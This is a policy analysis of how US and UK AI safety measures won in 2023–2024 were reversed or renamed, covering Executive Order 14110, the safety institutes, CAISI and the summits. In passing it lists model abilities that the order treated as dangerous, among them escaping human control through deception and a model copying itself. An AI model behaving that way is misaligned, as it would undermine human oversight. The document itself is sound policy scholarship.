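# AI safety policies reversed after being won without a public constituency

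## What was won in 2023 and 2024, and the claim about why it was lost

AI safety policy means government measures against severe harm from artificial intelligence, especially from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyber-attacks and people losing control of a system. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the United States and Britain adopted several such measures and drew other governments into a series of international summits. By June 2025, governments had revoked, renamed or redirected most of these efforts, although pollsters in both countries kept finding majorities in favour of regulating AI.

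The gains came in quick succession:

- On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which among much else obliged developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government.
- On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where, as Soder (2025) recalled, the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety.
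- In the same month Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the first publicly backed body of its kind in the world according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.
- In the week of the Bletchley summit the US government announced its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).
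- On 21 and 22 May 2024 a second summit, in Seoul, produced promises of greater transparency and stricter security from companies including OpenAI, Mistral and Google DeepMind.

The reversals took less than five months:

- On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
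- On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the third summit under the title "AI Action Summit", with "action" standing mainly for the adoption of AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from a Washington think tank.
- On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed UK AISI the AI Security Institute, as announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.
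- On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

A reversal is the full or partial undoing of a policy, whether by revocation, a new name with a changed remit, delay, loss of funds or non-enforcement. The revocation of the order clearly fits that definition, but the renamings are less clear. Kyle said that the British institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But in the same announcement the UK government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse, so the remit did change slightly. In the US, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and act as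 industry's main point of contact for testing. Carvao (2025) still saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an office can keep its staff and tests but use them for a different purpose. A renaming probably counts as a partial reversal, and its size depends on which tasks were dropped along with the old name.

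Paris is even harder to classify. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025) counted 60 signatories to the closing statement and noted that the United States and Britain refused to sign. But Britain complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance, and RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that the refusal might even show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Refusing to sign a weak statement is poor evidence that a government has given up on safety.

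### Inside channels and public constituencies

Advocates won much of this through briefings, advisers, seconded staff and personal access to decision-makers, without trying to mobilise the public. This approach suited the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when politicians urgently wanted to understand a technology they admitted they did not know, and few people could explain it well. The experts who could explain it got a hearing, and they used it to raise their worries about the risks as well. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht credits both UK AISI and the Bletchley summit to repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. This is the judgement of someone who works in the field, and he cites no record of who said what to Sunak. In Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce,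 Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, helped to secure voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, a few months before her department founded US AISI. Those commitments also came out of dealings between officials and firms.

A public constituency consists of people outside government who know of a policy, want it kept, and can do political damage to whoever removes it. Someone who tells a pollster that companies should test AI before release, but has never heard of an AI safety institute, does not belong to one. A professor who knows the institute well and values it does not belong to one either if all she can do is email an adviser who left with the last government. A constituency need not be a majority or come from the general electorate. A union or a trade association can form one if its members will campaign, sue, withhold donations or change their votes over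 the policy.

Biden's order directed agencies to take account of the views of industry, academics, civil society and labour unions, but consulting these groups did not make them a constituency for the order or give them a means of keeping it in force. Political scientists argue that a policy in force can create its own supporters, but this order had less than fifteen months to do so.

Issue salience is the weight voters give an issue when deciding how to vote, regardless of which side they favour. Suppose that 80 voters in 100 favour a testing rule and 20 oppose it, but only one supporter would switch parties over it, while three opponents would. A candidate who promises to repeal the rule gains a net two votes. In real elections, politicians act on guesses about how voters would react, so supporters who have never acted may still give a policy some protection. But asking voters whether they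 favour a policy can point a politician in the opposite direction from asking which issues matter most to them. On Leicht's reading, AI safety had strong support, but very few voters ranked it among the issues that mattered most to them.

### The claim under test

The claim is that these measures fell because nobody outside government would make removing them politically damaging. Leicht argued a version of it in February 2025, within weeks of the revocation. The first part of the claim is that the order, the institutes and the summits had no public constituency. This can be checked roughly by looking for protests, lawsuits, campaign promises and angry constituents around the time of the removals. The second part is that the measures would have survived if they had had a constituency. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence has to come from comparison, both with AI laws that outlasted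 the same governments and with popular policies in other fields that governments removed anyway.

The claim is also incomplete, because a lack of defenders explains why the measures were easy to remove but not why anyone wanted to remove them. Plenty of obscure government offices have no public constituency and last for decades because nobody bothers to close them. Most of the rival explanations supply the missing motive. Jess Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, listed several possible reasons for the change between Bletchley and Paris: new governments, other priorities that had become more urgent, and a stronger sense of competition over AI. To weigh each one against the claim, we need to know whether it would have been enough to end a measure that had determined defenders.

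### Rival explanations

Weak legal form is the least political of the rival explanations. A policy's legal form is the instrument it rests on, which determines who can undo the policy and how easily. A minister can undo a ministerial decision by announcing a new one, and a president can undo a predecessor's executive order with a signature. A US agency that wants to repeal one of its own rules must normally publish a proposal, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. Repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature, and withdrawing from a treaty usually takes formal notice to the other parties.

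None of the gains of 2023 and 2024 was a statute or a treaty. The reporting duties in Biden's executive order relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, but they existed only because the president had told the Commerce Department to impose them. US AISI began as a body to support the same order. Kyle renamed the British institute in a speech at a conference in Munich and explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the responsible House of Commons committee (Kyle, 2025). The summit declarations were not binding, and each host could choose a new theme. Seven weeks before the executive order was revoked, Leicht (2024) warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that it was in peril, and suggested that advocates might have done better to put their effort into funding and codifying the institutes.

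Weak legal form is a more plausible explanation for the reversals if statutes with equally little public backing survived 2025. It is less plausible if governments dismantled more binding policies just as quickly, or if vocal defenders saved a policy that rested only on a ministerial decision. This explanation overlaps with the lack of a constituency, because legislatures are more likely to pass statutes on subjects voters care about. Weak legal form may therefore itself be a result of the missing constituency.

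A change of party in power looks like the natural explanation for the reversal in Washington. Biden's AI order was the 59th entry in a list of revocations, and the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) gives the total for that day as 78 orders and memoranda. The list ran from racial equity and climate to pandemic response and the order of succession at the Treasury. Trump's opening statement of reasons attacked diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules but did not mention AI. He also revoked an order on lowering prescription drug costs, an aim few voters seem likely to oppose. The revocations seem more like a new president undoing his predecessor's work than a judgment on AI safety.

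Party turnover explains events outside the United States less well. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, but in December Leicht found that the new government was still mostly upholding the old one's safety commitments. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) reported in July 2024, more than three months before Americans voted, that the French hosts of the next summit had already moved the risks of frontier models down the agenda. If party turnover caused the reversals, they should closely follow elections and also affect unrelated policies of the losing side. Reversals without an election, and new governments that keep their predecessors' measures, are evidence against this explanation.

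Industry lobbying and rivalry with China are separate pressures that pushed the same way, and politicians tended to raise them together. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry", as Computer Weekly reported. The summit opened weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had startled American competitors with its latest model. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, concluded from Paris that lawmakers around the world now saw AI chiefly as a matter of competition. Lawfare found a similar shift among the G7 governments, whose leaders issued a statement on AI that left out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats. This evidence shows that governments talked about competition while they turned away from safety, but it doesn't show that any company asked for a particular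 repeal and got it.

Companies also did not all want the same thing. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited the survival of the US institute's core mission partly to industry groups, alongside lawmakers and the public. He was writing for an advocacy group, which had reason to describe the outcome as a success for broad support, but if he was right, the institute is a partial example of a constituency protecting a policy. The lobbying explanation needs documents or testimony showing that firms sought the removal of specific provisions beforehand, and those provisions must match the ones removed. The explanation based on rivalry with China would be supported if governments dropped duties likely to slow developers down and kept the testing that serves national security.

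The last rival explanation is that leaders changed their minds about the risk. Biden and Sunak left office, and nothing suggests that Trump or Vance had ever shared their view, so the change of leaders is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. In his letter of February 2025, Kyle said that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, which suggests that he still believed in the problem.

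Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 for *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, the closest thing to a systematic study of elite opinion. The texts showed sharper polarisation and more faith in technological fixes after the launch of ChatGPT. The sample is small, and executives do not sign or revoke government orders, so the study is better evidence about the climate of opinion than about the decisions themselves. Statements from the same office-holder before and after a reversal, giving a reason such as new test results, would support the explanation that officials changed their minds. That explanation fails in any case where the people who removed a measure had never favoured it.

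A single explanation may not cover every case. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) states that the two renamings and the changing theme of the summits each had an independent cause, though all of them moved away from testing for catastrophic risk before release. The paper is about technical verification and makes this claim in passing, without arguing for it. Still, the claim is plausible enough that it is safer to examine each case separately.

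### Six questions for each case

The same questions apply to each AI measure and to the policies from other fields that serve as comparisons:

- How did its advocates win it: through inside channels, a public campaign, a legislative vote or some mixture?
- What did it rest on, and who had the legal power to undo it?
- Who wanted it gone, for what stated reason, and had they ever supported it?
- Who defended it when the threat came, and what could they do to the people who removed it?
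- What exactly did the government undo: legal duties, money, staff, tasks or only a name?
- What survived, and did it survive because someone fought for it, because the law made removal slow, or because the new government had a use for it?

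## The revocation of the 2023 US executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110 was the only gain of 2023 and 2024 that put legal duties on AI developers, and it was the first to be reversed. Political Wire's *The Politics of Biden's New AI Order* (2023) quotes Politico's description of the 111-page order as a "laundry list of priorities", and much of it consisted of tasks for federal agencies. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that agencies had between 90 days and a year to complete these tasks, with those on safety and security due first. The Commerce Department, for instance, had to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Other parts of the order dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights.

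### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 was the part of the order that mattered for severe risks. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order (Federal Register, 2023) defines by their abilities. They are general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards that kept users away from these abilities.

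Any company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and the physical and cyber-security protecting it
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

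The red-team results were supposed to follow guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose results, but it did not require them to run any particular test or let officials stop a training run or a release.

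The Commerce Department had to define which models and machines the duty covered, and the order set thresholds for the meantime. Developers had to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster that just met this threshold would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general training threshold. A company that could train a reportable model in a week or two at a single site would therefore normally have had to report its hardware before it reported the model.

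Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models.

### Who wrote it, and who wanted it

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work. He chaired a White House meeting on AI that was scheduled three times a week, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico Magazine profile from the week of the signing. He worried about home-made bioweapons but said the White House was "just as worried about what scammers can do", and voice cloning kept him up at night. He had spent years campaigning against social media companies and wanted to avoid repeating Washington's failure to regulate them. Biden took a close interest in the order. Aides told Landers and Barr (*How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, 2023) that Obama had helped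 with the text.

In December 2023 Politico called researchers from the RAND Corporation, a large policy think tank, "a driving force" behind the order's reporting duties, in a summary reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023). Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out more of Politico's findings in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, published in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to those findings, RAND staff, including its senior information scientist, had supplied "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4. Cruz himself added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress the month before Biden signed it.

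Cruz wanted to discredit the order, so his account calls for some caution. But RAND did not deny helping, and the dispute is over how much it wrote. Its spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that the spokesperson told Politico that RAND exists to do research and share its expertise with policymakers.

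RAND's funding drew as much attention as the drafting. In April and May 2023 RAND received $15.5 million for research on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes a data-driven approach to giving and focuses heavily on catastrophic risks. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced the foundation's grants in the capital, including nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Some Horizon fellows worked for three of the senators most involved in the AI legislation then under discussion, and others worked in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security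 and State. Horizon's director said that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, and RAND said that its rules stopped funders from influencing its analysis.

This is good evidence that safety-minded experts had access, but weaker evidence that they influenced the order. Politico published the article more than two weeks before the signing, most of it concerns Congress, and it does not report that any Horizon fellow drafted any of the order. Access also did not secure everything these experts proposed. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI systems, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. Section 4.2 of the order required reports but did not require licences.

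The link to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is looser still. Matheny had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money before he joined the Biden White House. Once there, he brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy, under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructed the hiring from official records, but it credits Buchanan with the restriction of chip exports to China, not the executive order. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. RAND is therefore the only member of this network with a documented role in section 4. The fellows and CSET help explain why the White House was receptive.

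Other groups wanted other parts of the order, and some had members they could mobilise. Boak and O'Brien reported "significant pressure" on the White House from labour and civil-rights groups to address harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union met officials to make that case. After the signing, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, said she was "thrilled" that the order addressed current problems, such as automated tenant screening that might break housing law.

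The order had a public constituency, but mostly for its sections on civil rights and work, which contained most of what the ACLU and the unions had asked for. These groups could campaign, and the ACLU could sue. The reporting thresholds in section 4.2 had few supporters outside the expert world that produced them. Some allies of the ACLU and the unions regarded the concern with catastrophe as a distraction. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped to write Biden's earlier principles for AI, called it "speculative science fiction". In September 2023, the ACLU had joined other groups to brief Congress on civil rights as a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network. Politico judged that the order's size was partly an effort to hide this disagreement. The order gave both camps something to like.

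### From a rally in Iowa to the first day in office

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023 (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*), Trump promised to cancel the order, which Biden had signed 33 days earlier. He also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans and accused Biden's homeland security secretary of using it to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. People who knew the order only from that rally would have taken it for a measure about political speech, although its requirement to report training runs had nothing to do with what citizens could say online.

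The Republican platform of July 2024 made the promise party policy and broadened the complaint against the order. It called the order "dangerous" and said that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology" (quoted in TIME that summer). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the prospect of repeal. Several think tanks and another industry group, TechNet, had attacked the order from the start. In December 2023 the investor Ben Horowitz criticised efforts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's computing thresholds, and said that his firm would back candidates who agreed with it.

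Horowitz's complaint is weak evidence for the lobbying explanation. It comes close to the kind of evidence that would support it, since an investor with money to spend objected to a provision that was later removed. But Trump revoked the entire order, so a complaint about any part of it would have matched what he removed. The timing doesn't fit neatly either, because Trump boasted in June 2024 that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million, six months after he promised in Iowa to revoke the order. Industry support may have strengthened the pledge or helped get it into the platform, but it is harder to argue that those donations produced it.

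The order's origins gave its opponents another argument for removing its reporting duties, which had been won through inside channels and had no public following. In a September 2024 letter, Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech, drafted by a think tank with ties to the AI companies that stood to gain from it, and demanded a list of everyone at RAND who had worked on it. The attack on the order had already begun, however, when Politico reported on RAND about two weeks after the Cedar Rapids rally.

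Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as he had promised, without a vote in Congress. He reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House on 17 March in a White House letter that cites the laws on emergency powers, one of which Biden had used for the order's cloud rules.

Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on 23 January. The order (Federal Register, 2025) declares a policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance" and gives the president's advisers 180 days to draw up an action plan for it. According to Fortune (2025), the administration said that Biden's order had set "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. Censorship had been the theme of the rally, but the order addresses it only in a line about keeping AI systems free of ideological bias.

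### What lapsed and what remained

Revoking the order in January 2025 ended its instructions to agencies but did not cancel everything they had done under it. The replacement order required three of Trump's advisers, on science, AI and national security, to review all of those actions and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions as the law allowed, and grant companies every available exemption in the meantime.

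Agencies had already completed much of the work when the order was revoked. Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, recorded the Biden administration's claim at the end of 2024 that agencies had met all their deadlines except a few that fell in 2025. That was the administration's assessment of its own work. Many of the tasks were to produce reports and plans, which the revocation could not undo, though it could remove the reason to act on them.

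The clearest loss was the requirement to report training runs, which the government had applied at least once. Another law firm note, Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, reports that the Commerce Department had collected initial responses from major developers and computing providers to a mandatory survey.

Commerce had also tried to give the duty a firmer basis. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys the defence industry, published a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau planned to add the AI reports to its regulations for such surveys. Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter and, in later quarters when they had nothing new to declare, would have had to confirm that, according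 to the summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the reporting rule more than ten months after the order and a little over four months before the revocation. AGORA still listed it as unfinished in November 2024. A tracking site's copy of the proposal showed no matching final rule in February 2026. This is weak evidence, since automatic matching can miss documents, but it fits the direction of policy. If Commerce had finished the rule in time, the new administration would have had to go through a formal process to repeal it. The administration could still have exempted companies in the meantime, so a final rule would probably have kept the reports coming for some months and led to a public argument.

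The White House budget office's two memoranda on government use of AI partly survived the order's revocation. They were the part of the order's legacy closest to what the civil-rights groups had wanted. The first, M-24-10 of March 2024, required federal agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools were not harming the public. The second, M-24-18 of October 2024, covered how agencies buy AI. On 23 January 2025, Trump gave the budget office 60 days to revise both memoranda rather than abolishing them, and in April it replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The new memoranda put much more weight on speed and adoption, but M-25-21 kept a chief AI officer in each agency and still required testing and an impact assessment before an agency used AI for "high-impact" decisions.

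The testing institute inside NIST also continued, under a new name from June 2025. Companies had promised at the Seoul summit to share safety-test information with governments, so TIME expected that repeal might make no immediate difference to national security. The order had made reporting compulsory, but the Seoul promise was voluntary, and a company that broke it risked some embarrassment.

Trump at first left in place two of Biden's other AI orders, both from January 2025. One promoted data centres on federal land and the other dealt partly with AI in cyber-security. Wiley found both still in force two days after the revocation. The new administration was therefore revoking Biden's AI orders selectively, and for the moment it kept the ones that helped to build the technology or defend against China.

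### Who objected

Critics objected to the plan to repeal the order months before anyone could act on it. In TIME's article on the platform, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the order one of the decade's biggest achievements in AI policy and said that losing it would feel like starting from zero. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, warned that people would lose protection from biased automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, feared that the order would be repealed before it had time to make a lasting difference. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, pointed to polls in which both parties' voters wanted safety laws.

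These are researchers, campaigners and a former official. They could explain what would be lost through repeal, and journalists listened to them, but none of them could make Trump suffer politically for it. The article quotes no elected Democrat. That is weak evidence about the party's leaders, because the article was about a platform and appeared about six months before the revocation. They may well have protested in January 2025, but their protests would have had little force by then. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so Democrats could not have passed a law to restore the order. A credible threat to make the repeal an issue at the next election would have mattered, but such a threat was hard to believe because voters had other priorities.

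### Whether public support could have saved it

Trump could revoke the order without anyone's consent. Private groups had little chance of stopping him in court, because executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable against the government, as Trump's replacement order does. Public support could have protected the order only by changing Trump's mind, electing a different president, or getting the same duties into law before he took office.

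Changing Trump's mind would have required pressure from people whose votes or money he needed. The unions and civil-rights groups behind parts of the order were allies of the Democrats and had little support to withdraw from him. Republican voters could have put pressure on him, and TIME's article cites a poll in which 75% of them preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first. But the poll question was not about the order. A voter could want AI companies to be careful, believe Trump's claim that Biden's order was a censorship scheme, and welcome the repeal.

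An episode from Trump's second term gives a rough idea of how much support for AI regulation within his own coalition mattered. On 21 May 2026, he indefinitely postponed signing an order that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models, while executives he had invited to the ceremony were already on their way to Washington. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that his former AI adviser, David Sacks, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played a key role in lobbying against it, although much of Trump's base favoured regulation. The lobbyists' direct access to Trump outweighed his base's support for regulation that day, but their success was short-lived, since he signed an order on AI and security on 2 June. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) describes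 that order as a cyber-security measure on its face, while Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) takes it as a sign of a more cautious approach. Keeping Biden's order would have been harder for Trump than signing his own, because it would have meant breaking a campaign promise and leaving a rival's order in place.

The bulk revocation made the AI order even harder to save. Trump revoked 78 documents at once, including even the order on prescription drug costs. He opened by calling the previous administration's practices "deeply unpopular", without distinguishing between the documents. To keep an order off such a list, someone close to the president has to ask for an exception, and the people who wrote the AI order lost that kind of access the same day.

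Voters could have saved the order by electing Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, but AI policy moved far too few votes in 2024 to decide the presidential election.

People close to the order saw, while there was still time to act, that it needed support from Congress. A RAND paper of April 2024, which Cruz quoted to criticize its authors, warned that a new president could overturn the order and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent. Fields-Meyer made the same point to TIME. Congress then had more than 80 AI bills before it, and TIME thought none of them likely to become law soon. If broad public backing could have made a difference anywhere, it was in 2024, by helping one narrow bill on reporting pass a divided Congress. Even that bill would have been unlikely to pass, since the Republican candidate had already promised to repeal the order it would protect.

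Once Trump had won, no realistic amount of public support would have kept Executive Order 14110 in force. Its individual parts were less certain to go, because the replacement order left officials to decide which agency actions conflicted with the new policy. At that stage, a determined group could have fought to keep a memorandum or a survey with some hope of success. Such groups may have helped the rules on government use of AI survive, but a simpler explanation is that the administration needed those rules. It wanted every agency to adopt AI quickly, which still required someone in each agency to be responsible for AI and a way to find out whether the tools worked.

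## The US AI Safety Institute after the executive order

Biden's order gave US AISI much of its early work, but the Commerce Department had set up the institute separately and on its own legal footing, as The Conference Board, a business research group, noted in January 2025. The institute belonged to NIST, a permanent agency with staff and a budget from Congress, so it remained in place when Trump revoked the order on 20 January. However, Congress had never formally authorised the institute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A commerce secretary could therefore change or close it without a vote in Congress.

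The institute's access to unreleased models came from voluntary agreements, not from the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed formal agreements in August 2024 to let it test their models, according to the online wiki EA Crux Project. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agreements did not lapse with the order's reporting duty, and they gave the new administration an easy way to find out what the most powerful models could do before their release.

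### From safety to standards

Even so, the institute's future was uncertain in the first months of 2025. The administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government, which particularly threatened an institute little more than a year old. The institute had no part in the Paris summit in February, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) describes it as bracing for changes since Trump took office. Axios reported on 29 May that an early draft of the press release on the new name left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Lutnick instead announced the name CAISI, which left out "safety".

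Lutnick complained that officials had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. This was an odd charge against a body that had no power to regulate or censor anyone. His list of tasks told CAISI to:

- test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors in the latter
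- help industry to write voluntary standards
- resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The list does not mention people losing control of an AI system, although the words "such as" leave room for it. Most of the testing work survived, and the clearest addition was a duty to argue against other countries' rules. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the focus on security and evaluation. He said the challenge for lawmakers was to give CAISI enough resources and authority, as MacKenzie reported.

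For almost a year, the new arrangement looked like a success for those who had wanted to keep the institute. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The government's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks, by the count in Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. In May 2026, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

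### The directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. The department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post account that White House officials forced him out once they realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The two accounts are compatible, since the department's version gives no reason for the change of mind within days.

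His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and the department said it expected to name a new director within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running it.

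### The end of public reports

The most serious loss came in June 2026, a year after the first renaming. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's new order on AI and security, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Testing continued inside the government.

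One motive was security, since Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyber-attacks and a detailed public account of such abilities might help an attacker. Another was rivalry over who would control testing. Some officials thought the June order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone in the administration objected to a particular finding.

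Despite the halt, CAISI released an assessment on 17 July of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable model at its release among those whose weights anyone can download, and potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese models of that kind. The staff had apparently kept their technical standards, since an office bent on disparaging Chinese AI would not choose to publish these findings. But the release still fits a policy of keeping quiet about American models while publicly warning about Chinese ones. In late November the centre's official page still listed the assessment under its news.

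CAISI was losing influence inside the government as well. In June the Commerce Department blocked foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but the outcome depended on a contest between officials and business leaders with access to Trump, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it belongs to the network that helped win these policies. Its other evidence comes from public documents and is easier to check. The safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of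 software vulnerabilities across agencies, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that CAISI was not taking part.

### Closer to the White House

The White House became more involved in running CAISI over the same months. In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

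On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money. Neither prediction had been tested by then, and outsiders have few ways to check them when the arrangement is informal.

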